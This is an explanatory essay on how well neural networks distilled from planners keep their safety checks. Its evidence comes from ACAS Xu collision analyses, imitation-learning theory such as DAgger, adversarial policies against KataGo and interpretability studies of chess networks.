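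A network that passed all ten tests could still allow a collision. A proof that it orders a turn when an intruder is dead ahead doesn't establish that the turn is early or sharp enough. The proof also covers only one decision, while the system issues a new advisory every second and each turn changes the inputs to the next decision. Determining whether following the advisories prevents collisions requires analyzing the aircraft and controller as a closed loop, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

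### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the networks' closed-loop safety. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder flying straight. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

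Their method, backward reachability, starts from the collisions. They defined an unsafe state as one where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, and divided these states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they ran the equations of motion back one second to find where the aircraft could have been. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions and kept only the ones where the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. Repeating this step traces the possible histories of a collision. If no positions remain, that group is unreachable. If a history reaches back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, an ordinary encounter can end in a near mid-air collision under the networks' advisories.

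Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid (quantisation) to keep the number of network runs manageable. Whenever the rounded system had a collision, they replayed the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft then missed each other, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and tried again.

The search found real collisions within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, which starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get clear in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving out of its path. The networks turn the ownship back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A system can cause such collisions even if it reduces the total number.

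Random testing finds such cases slowly. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17.07 unsafe paths per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have found none. The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. At equal altitude, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

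The method can also prove safety. With the ownship's speed restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran showed in about 32 minutes that the quantised system had no unsafe paths. At 950–1,000 feet per second they found unsafe paths, and with a finer grid they found a collision in the original networks at 964 feet per second. The proof covers only the quantised system, which rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. In that time, two aircraft meeting head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, close 2,400 feet, more than twice the width of the danger zone. Bak and Tran describe the further work needed to cover the moments between checks, but did not do it.

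Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the networks but never on the table, so their results do not show that compression caused the collisions, despite the paper's title. A table with the same operating range might also fail when a slow ownship has no time to escape. Another case points more clearly to the networks. A few seconds before impact, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles are the same direction, so the table should treat them alike, but they lie at opposite ends of a network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. Running the same search on the original table would distinguish failures in the plan from those introduced by compression.

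### Two exact repairs

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) uses a design called a Safety Net to correct the networks' mistakes. After training, the researchers run every state in the original table through the networks and record the correct advisory wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks this table of errors first and uses a network only if the state isn't listed. A less accurate network therefore requires a larger table of errors but doesn't make the system less accurate.

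They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and assumes both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. VCAS gives vertical advisories, such as climb or descend.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
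| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

In VCAS, correcting the last 2.23% of states takes over 150 times as much storage as the networks that handle the rest. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. They warn against using these results to predict the size of a certified system, because the full ACAS Xu specification involves far more states. Boniol and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that networks with a Safety Net would need at least 65 MB for one ACAS Xu table, even with one of the inputs fixed.

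Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams. They write each of the six remaining inputs as a binary number, 30 bits in all, and the diagram tests the bits one at a time until it reaches an advisory. An ordinary decision tree would repeat the same sequences of tests in many places, but the diagram stores each repeated part once and links to it wherever it is needed. This works well because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Testing the bits in a better order cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

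The five diagrams take up 1.8–2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each of the original tables. Boniol and colleagues checked the resulting program against every table entry and found no disagreement. On a desktop computer, the program averaged 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks. Because the diagrams are exact, a property proved for them also holds for the table.

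In exchange for this accuracy, the diagrams omit the scores and record only the best advisory. Without scores, they can't combine the dangers from several intruders, so Boniol and colleagues limit them to encounters with one. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The final Safety Nets have a similar limitation, because Christensen and colleagues got better agreement by training their networks to pick the best advisory instead of estimating all the scores.

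Both designs are exact only for the discrete grid of states in the table. Real distances and angles fall between grid points, so the system rounds them to the nearest stored state, and a result that matches the table may still be wrong for the actual position. An earlier Safety Net from 2021, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, verified the networks across the continuous regions between grid points, but only for aircraft with no vertical separation, flying at fixed speeds.

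A Safety Net also differs from a run-time safety filter, because it restores the table's advisory, even a bad one, without predicting whether the aircraft will collide. Both repairs need a complete list of states with the planner's decision for each. ACAS Xu has such a list because seven numbers describe an encounter. The delivery robot's manufacturer has a million recorded decisions but no list of all the streets, vans and pedestrians the robot might meet.

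## Situations the planner never visited

The delivery robot's training records cover only situations that its planner met, and the planner's safety check narrows these further. Because the planner always slows beside a parked van, no record shows the robot passing one at full speed, and very few show it recovering from a near-accident. A student network could match the planner on every record and still have no examples of what to do after a mistake.

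Suppose the student fails to slow for one van, perhaps because the van has an unusual shape. The robot is then beside the van at full speed when the student makes its next decision. In the records, the robot travelled at full speed only where the pavement was clear, and the right action there was nearly always to carry on. The student may carry on again, so its first error makes a second one more likely. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the network meets in use.

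### How errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that *J* is the expected total cost of a run of *T* decisions. The student trains on the teacher's own runs and disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the situations the teacher meets. The chance of at least one error in a run is then at most *T*ε. After an error, the student may face unfamiliar situations for the rest of the run, and each remaining decision can cost up to 1. There are at most *T* of these, so

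$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the extra cost could reach 10, out of a possible 100. The bound is fairly realistic for the worst kind of task, in which nothing can undo a first error and every decision from then on costs 1. The average extra cost in that case would be about 4.9.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a different bound for a student whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself:

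$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the extra cost in the same example is at most 0.1. But if even the teacher cannot recover from the error, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 10 again.

If the robot's only cost is a collision, and a collision ends the run, the total cost is never more than 1. Even a student trained only on the planner's own runs departs from the planner's choices in at most one run in ten, so its extra cost is at most 0.1, which still allows one extra collision every ten runs. To do much better, the student has to recover from its errors. Suppose that passing a van at full speed adds two percentage points to the risk of a collision, even if the planner takes over at the next decision, and that no other error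 is worse. Then *u* is 0.02, and a student that keeps its error rate at 0.001 on its own path causes at most one extra collision in 500 runs.

Foster, Block and Misra replied to the older analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They argue that the quadratic penalty comes partly from treating ε as fixed, although longer runs also supply more training decisions. Instead of the error rate per decision, they analyse how far the student's complete runs differ from the teacher's. For a student trained with the logarithmic loss on *n* runs of a deterministic teacher, the extra cost is at most a constant multiple of

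$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total cost of a run and |Π| is the number of different policies the student could learn. If every decision can cost 1, *R* equals *T* and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run. If only a single collision counts, *R* is 1 and the length drops out altogether.

This result assumes that one of the policies the student could learn matches the teacher exactly and that the number of possible policies does not grow with the length of the run. The second assumption holds if the same network makes every decision, but the first may fail if the planner's simulations involve more computation than the network can perform. The bound is generally weaker and shrinks more slowly as *n* grows if the teacher chooses partly at random, as many tree searches do. At 200 decisions per delivery, the manufacturer's million records cover only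 5,000 deliveries. A network with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each has a log|Π| of up to 1.1 million, so on this crude count the bound would be far above one collision per delivery and would guarantee nothing.

### Letting the student make mistakes in training

Ross and colleagues developed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The robot's manufacturer would begin as before, by recording the planner's decisions and training a student on them. It would then let the student control the robot and record every situation the student reaches. For each one, the planner computes the action it would have taken, and the manufacturer adds that action to the training data. The manufacturer then trains a new student on all the data collected so far and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the student that does best in validation.

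In early rounds, the planner can make some of the decisions so that a poor student doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach. When the student fails to slow for a van, the planner's answer at the next decision shows how to recover. Because the student makes real mistakes, this training would also have to happen in a simulator.

A planner is a convenient teacher for DAgger because it can label thousands of situations, a task a human expert would find tedious. In one of their first experiments, Ross and colleagues used a near-optimal planner to teach a student to play Super Mario Bros. They also proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *T*, at least one of the students does almost as well in the situations it reaches itself as the best single policy could on all the collected data. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly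 convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have.

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) illustrate the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert chooses to go straight, which is easy to copy. A student that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert for almost the whole run.

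AggreVaTe lets the student drive until a random moment, tries one action, and then hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. It records the total penalty from that moment on and uses it as the training target. If an action leaves even the expert unable to avoid the cliff, the penalty is very high, so the student learns not to take that action.

However, these costs are calculated as if the expert will be driving afterwards. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. If the expert can handle the short road, its costs will favour that road, and a less capable student may take it and fall. Similarly, a planner that passes close to pedestrians because it can stop in time could teach the robot's student to pass just as close, even if the student can't stop as reliably.

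### A safety check distilled in Pac-Man

Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, used a variant of DAgger to distil a tree search with an explicit safety check. They tested it in Pac-Man, where the player must eat all the food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, which move at random in this version. Their maze has about 10¹⁶ possible states, too many to solve exactly, but the food doesn't affect whether a ghost can catch Pac-Man, and ignoring it leaves about 10⁷ states.

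This made it practical to use a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete description of a system. Before each move, the checker calculates the best possible chance, for each available action, of avoiding the ghosts over the next eight steps. The search may start only with actions that have the highest chance. In this implementation, the check added eight seconds to a search that took nine, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained a network to predict these chances in three milliseconds.

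In each round of training, the network played 4,000 games of up to 300 steps. Whenever its prediction for any action was off by more than 0.2, the state and the correct values were added to the training data. Ordinary DAgger adds every state the network visits. Adding only the states it gets wrong makes rare but crucial decisions a larger share of the data.

They then trained a second network to copy the complete search, including the first network's predictions, so that it could play without searching. The table shows how often each version survived for 300 steps or won.

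| Controller | Games survived | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check alone | 70% | |
| Network copy of the check, alone | 58% | |
| Same kind of network, trained on random states | 18% | |
| Search with the exact check on its first action | 90% | |
| Search with the network copy on its first action | 71% | |
| Search without a check | | 55% |
| Search with the network copy throughout the tree | | 87% |
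| Network trained to copy that last search | | 64% |
| Same kind of network, trained on random states | | 15% |

Networks trained on well-chosen states did far better than networks trained on the same number of random states, both at predicting danger and at playing the whole game. But their copy of the check was still clearly weaker than the original. When it replaced the exact check on the first action of the search, a ghost caught Pac-Man in 29% of games, up from 10%.

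The copy was fast enough for the search to apply it throughout the tree, and this version won 87% of its games. The final network, playing without any search, won 64%. That is 23 percentage points below its teacher, but above both the search without a check and the 44% that earlier research reported for human players on the same maze. The teacher used a learned copy of the safety check, so the final network was two rounds of imitation away from the original check. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a game in which Pac-Man survives without eating everything counts as a draw.

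Chakraborty and colleagues also tested Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. They judged the students on complete games because a student can agree with its teacher on most moves and still lose by stepping into a hole once. The game is small enough for the model checker to calculate the best policy exactly. That policy won 93% of games, and a student trained on it won 81%. With tree search as the teacher, the figures were 77% and 69%. The better teacher produced a better student, but even with the exact policy as its teacher and 760,000 training examples, the student fell 12 percentage points short.

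### Go programs in positions they misjudge

Experiments with the Go program KataGo suggest that putting the search back can help a network that fails in unfamiliar situations, but may not be enough. KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero does, so its network's move probabilities and the estimated chances of winning that its search relies on both depend on the positions that arise when it plays itself.

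Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against the network alone by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They then added a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the rule hardly changed KataGo's strength in normal play.

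The researchers trained another adversary against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. KataGo's network sometimes evaluates a large group of stones as safe when the opponent can capture it. The adversary learned to steer games towards such positions. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it won all 1,000 games against the original network without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play better than any human, the adversary still won 97.3% of games. At ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it won 72% of 50 games.

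The search has trouble correcting this error because it relies on the network's estimates. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in positions where KataGo is about to lose the group. Suppose also that, of 4,096 simulations, 4,000 stop before the capture and return 0.99, while the other 96 reach it and return 0. The average is 0.967, so the search still rates the move highly. More simulations would help if they followed the opponent's best replies far enough to reach the capture. In the games Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

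In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the weakness, and newly trained adversaries beat all three. First, they tested networks from KataGo's developer, who had started some of the training games from known examples of the weakness. Second, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Third, they built a Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network.

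| Go program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | None | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on known examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on known examples, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on known examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
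| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI. The adversaries differ between programs, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but when the same adversary faced the same program, its win rate fell as the program searched more. The drop was sometimes large, as with another adversary trained against the nine-round version, which won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. How much search helps seems to depend on how hard it is for the search to reach a position that exposes the network's error.

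The repeated rounds of attack and defence resemble DAgger, because each round adds situations in which the current student fails. KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against. But Tseng and colleagues found that it didn't reliably apply what it had learned to other versions of the same weakness, even when a human would find the differences trivial. Examples of recoveries beside vans might likewise not prepare the robot to recover beside a hedge.

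These win rates come from opponents trained to find KataGo's mistakes, so they don't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary games. People had played with KataGo for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had publicly exploited the weakness. A delivery robot would usually face pedestrians who aren't trying to cause a collision, but it would make far more decisions than anyone could test.

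Go networks can also misevaluate rare positions without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines a problem with an unusual sequence of captures. The network's evaluations were badly wrong, possibly because the pattern is too rare in its training data. Two solvers, which are programs that search until they can prove the result, still solved the problem, one after 46,557 nodes and the other after 522,342. A solver that uses a network to decide what to search first may waste time when the network is wrong, but its proof doesn't depend on the network's evaluation.

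AlphaZero-style programs show a similar gap in games with known solutions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested them on Connect Four and Chomp and found that they could play well overall while persistently failing to follow the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Training with more information from the known solutions substantially reduced the gap.

A program can still search for its own errors when no exact solution exists. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a change to the search in chess training that favours positions the network is likely to misevaluate. In one example, the network rated a position as almost exactly even (0.004) when its true value was closer to −0.82, a clear loss. Including such positions in the training games makes the next network more likely to evaluate them correctly.

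How a safety check makes its final judgement matters more than how much the planner searches. If the robot's planner simulates ten steps and then uses a network to estimate whether the last situation is safe, a mistaken estimate can let a dangerous plan through. Simulating more steps helps only if the simulation reaches the collision. A rule that tests the simulated positions directly, like the rule against early passing, doesn't have this weakness, but the designers have to know exactly what to forbid.

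### When students generalise better than their teachers

Distillation can also improve performance in new situations. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained students on a fixed set of environments and tested them on similar new ones. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target from different angles. Students trained on two, four or eight angles scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11 respectively on new angles. Testing only on the training angles would have hidden almost all of this difference, because all the students scored about 1.17 on them.

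They also combined several students into an ensemble by averaging their outputs. With four training angles, an ensemble of 100 students scored 0.98 on new angles, compared with 0.78 for one student. Their theory suggests why both methods help. Under strict assumptions about symmetry, it bounds the student's shortfall by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training data covers more of the possible variations, and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of students.

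A harder test used Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent must find its way to a goal. The teacher scored 0.92 in the training layouts and 0.74 in new ones. To get more varied examples, Weltevrede and colleagues let a separate policy explore at the start of each run before the teacher took over. An ensemble of ten students trained on this data matched the teacher's 0.92 in the training layouts and did significantly better than the teacher in the new ones. Collecting the extra data took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher.

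The manufacturer could use the same approach by starting its planner from situations the planner normally avoids, such as travelling at full speed beside a van. This would provide examples of recovery without waiting for a student to make each mistake. However, these experiments measured average return, a score for completing the task, but not the violation rate.

The teacher in Four Rooms was also a policy network trained by trial and error, and it had difficulty with unfamiliar layouts, so its students could outperform it. A planner, by contrast, can run a new simulation on a street it has never encountered, and its check will still work if its model covers the people and obstacles there. To match that, the student would have to work out the danger in a single pass through the network.

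## How much look-ahead a single pass can hold: evidence from chess

A policy network passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence, so it does the same amount of computation however hard the decision is. A search can do more computation on harder problems. Chess is a good place to measure the effect of this difference because researchers can run the same program with and without search and can also examine its network's internal computations.

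### Fixed depth and growing problems

Suppose that working out whether an action is safe takes a chain of *n* steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If a network has *L* layers and each layer can complete at most *k* of these steps, the network can finish the chain only if

$$n\le kL$$

A 15-layer network that computes one step per layer cannot complete a chain of 20 steps in a single pass. A search that runs 400 simulations in sequence calls such a network up to 400 times, so a single move can draw on up to 6,000 layers applied one after another.

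This limit applies only to chains without a shortcut. Simulating a robot at constant speed for 20 steps takes 20 updates, but multiplying its speed by the time gives the same position in one step. The closest-approach formula in the aircraft system is such a shortcut. A layer can also examine many possibilities in parallel, so considering five actions need not take more layers than considering one. A network that has stored the answer to a situation needs no chain, although no one could build a network large enough to store an answer for every chess position or street.

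Some situations will therefore require more look-ahead than a given network can hold, but we can't tell from this limit how common they are. Slowing beside a parked van may take only a few steps of reasoning, while responding to a cyclist who swerves around a dog and forces a pedestrian off the kerb may take many more.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared chess networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The share of puzzles solved was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Apart from the dip at four layers, depth helped up to about 16 layers but not beyond that. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, so extra depth might still help if the number of parameters could increase.

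### Chess programs with and without search

In their main experiment, Ruoss and his co-authors distilled Stockfish 16, a chess program that relies on search, into a network with 270 million parameters. For positions from 10 million human games, Stockfish searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after it. The network learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, it rates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the one with the highest rating.

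They also tested AlphaZero with and without search, and did the same with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained the same way. Both have a policy output, which chooses a move in one pass, and a value output, which rates positions. A player that uses only the value output has to rate the position after each legal move.

| Player | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
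| AlphaZero, value only | None beyond the next move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | None beyond the next move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish's student | None beyond the next move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

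The puzzles test look-ahead better than whole games do, because each has one clearly winning line and the player must find every move in it. AlphaZero's policy without search failed about ten times as many puzzles as the full program, and Leela's policy failed almost 30 times as many as Leela with search. The network distilled from Stockfish solved over 95% of the puzzles but still failed 23 times as many as Stockfish.

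In both AlphaZero and Leela, choosing moves with the value output instead of the policy output closed about two-thirds of the gap to search on puzzles. Looking one move ahead may therefore recover much of what a policy loses without search. But the two outputs were also trained on different targets (visit counts for the policy, game results for the value), which could explain part of the improvement.

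Searchless networks have improved since these tests. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network, BT4, on puzzles with a forced checkmate. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) retested BT4 on the same puzzles for mates in one to four moves, but for mates in five it kept only the puzzles that take exactly five moves.

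| Moves to checkmate | Solved in one pass per move, Lin and colleagues | Solved in one pass per move, Miłosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 58.0% |

A longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. After the correct first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If that remainder is as hard as the separate mate-in-four puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues' figures imply that the network finds that first move 58.0/77.2, or about 75%, of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two.

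Chess moves don't correspond to the robot's simulated steps, so these percentages can't be used to predict how a robot would do. But they suggest that a network's accuracy falls gradually as the necessary look-ahead grows. This decline could go completely undetected in a test with mostly short-range hazards.

### Rules that depend on missing information

More layers would not help with a check that depends on information missing from the network's input. For example, a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but Stockfish's student receives only the current board and a few counters. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added ordinary software that looks for moves that would make a position occur for the third time and sets their chance of winning to 50% before the student chooses. This catches the move that completes the repetition, but the student still can't plan ahead to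 avoid being forced into one.

They needed a second workaround because their training data scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. In a winning position, the student could therefore switch between plans without finishing any of them. When its top five moves all score above 99%, the software uses Stockfish, the student's teacher, to choose among them. The finished player therefore still relies on a hand-written check and occasional help from Stockfish.

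The delivery robot could have the same problem with memory. If its planner tracks a child who ran behind the van three seconds ago, but the student receives only the current camera image, no amount of training will teach the student to brake because of that child.

### Signs of look-ahead inside a network

A network that solves most chess puzzles might look ahead, or it might recognise patterns that usually go with winning moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network to find out which it does. They chose puzzles that Leela solves but that are hard to solve without considering future moves. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

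Leela's network has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads in its layers copy information between squares. Researchers can therefore look for information about a future move in the activations for the squares where that move would take place.

Their first method, activation patching, tests whether the network uses the information stored at a square. The researchers make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, which greatly alters Leela's answer but hardly affects a weaker network's. They run Leela on both boards and save the activations. Then they rerun the original board, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the odds of the correct move fall sharply, the network was using the information stored at that square. The square where the third move would land was unusually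 important.

Ablation means removing a connection and measuring the damage. An attention head has a 64-by-64 table that sets how much information each square receives from every other. In one head, a single entry carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting only this entry to zero had an outsized effect on the odds of the correct move.

The last method, probing, trains a small model to read a fact from the activations. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, the probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. But a network may store information it never uses, so a successful probe is weaker evidence than patching or ablation.

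Diogo Cruz extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). He found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. His probes also found information about the opponent's moves, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network uses it. This matters for safety because the robot's check depends on what the pedestrian might do as well as on its own next step.

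Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence in one position where White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on the square h7. They split BT4's computation into simpler components and found one that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. When they made the network treat h7 as defended, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The network was using the opponent's possible replies to judge its own move, much as a safety check does. Across many positions, the components behind its two most likely moves overlapped by only about 7% on average, which suggests it assesses different moves largely in parallel.

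Look-ahead also appears outside chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. Both groups found planning inside the networks and evidence that it influences their moves.

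Jenner and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that a network trained on a search's choices can learn to look ahead in some positions without being explicitly trained to. A student network could therefore keep a form of its teacher's simulation.

### Correct answers that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found that the same Leela network can compute the right move and then play a different one. They used the logit lens, which zeroes the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and sends what remains to the output. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there.

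In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore complete the winning line if given the first move.

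They repeated all three earlier tests on these puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, removing the attention entry that carries information back from the third move had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 entries together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that entry cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

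Look-ahead was probably not the only reason the correct move came to rank first. Among forgotten puzzles where patching found look-ahead and where the correct move ranked first just before the last layer, removing that entry made the move lose first place in only 29.9%. In the rest, other connections or simpler patterns were enough to keep it there.

The forgotten solutions tend to look risky. A sacrifice appears in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. Comparing the two ratings would have favored the correct move in those cases, but a single pass of the policy doesn't make that comparison.

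To find out what overrides the solution, Sandmann and colleagues scored the moves favoured at each layer on measures such as the safety of the player's own king and the threats against the opponent. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while later layers gave more weight to defence. The researchers then altered the activations to counter this shift, a technique called steering. The best setting reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats just before the last layer and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

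They call the preferences behind the override "safety priors", meaning a cautious style of chess. The network had computed a good move, but a preference that usually helps it play well outweighed the result. The network didn't lose a constraint or break a rule.

Steering probably did more than recover answers the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. In total, it solved 519 extra puzzles and no longer solved 129 others. Since puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, any push towards bolder play may help. The last layer causes many of the overrides, but deleting it would do far more harm than good, because stopping just before it lowers the network's Elo from 2268 to 1670.

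The training target does not explain the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of visits on average and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Such positions probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned caution from ordinary games and applied it in positions where caution is wrong.

Lin and colleagues used a different method and found a similar case in BT4. In a position with a mate in one, the network gave a capture by a pawn a probability of 35.8% and the mating move 28.8%. Removing one of White's own pawns, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move's probability to 91.7%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. The mistake is surprising in such a strong network, but this is only one position, and BT4 solves over 99% of mates in one.

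The habit could have the opposite effect in the robot. Carrying on is the right action on most streets, so a network might carry on even after working out that a pedestrian could step into the robot's path. An engineer who found this calculation with probes or patching would still have to test whether it decides the action before concluding that the robot would brake.

### Training the network to play without search

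Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitating a search prepares a network poorly for playing without one. First, visit counts show how much the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, so their distribution differs from that of the positions the network reaches without it.

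They tried to correct both problems by having BT4 play against itself with no search and rewarding moves that improved its estimated result. Left alone, this kind of training can settle on a few favourite moves and stop trying others. They therefore added a penalty based on the original network's probabilities π₀ and the new network's probabilities π:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

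The penalty becomes very large if the new network assigns almost no probability to a move that had a substantial probability in the original, but it is barely affected by moves that already had almost none.

After 2,000 training steps, one version showed modest gains. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles and from 77.2% to 81.4% on mates in four, and its playing strength rose by about 12 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 71% of these the correct move was its second choice.

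| Probability the original network gave the solution | Positions it got wrong | Share corrected by training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

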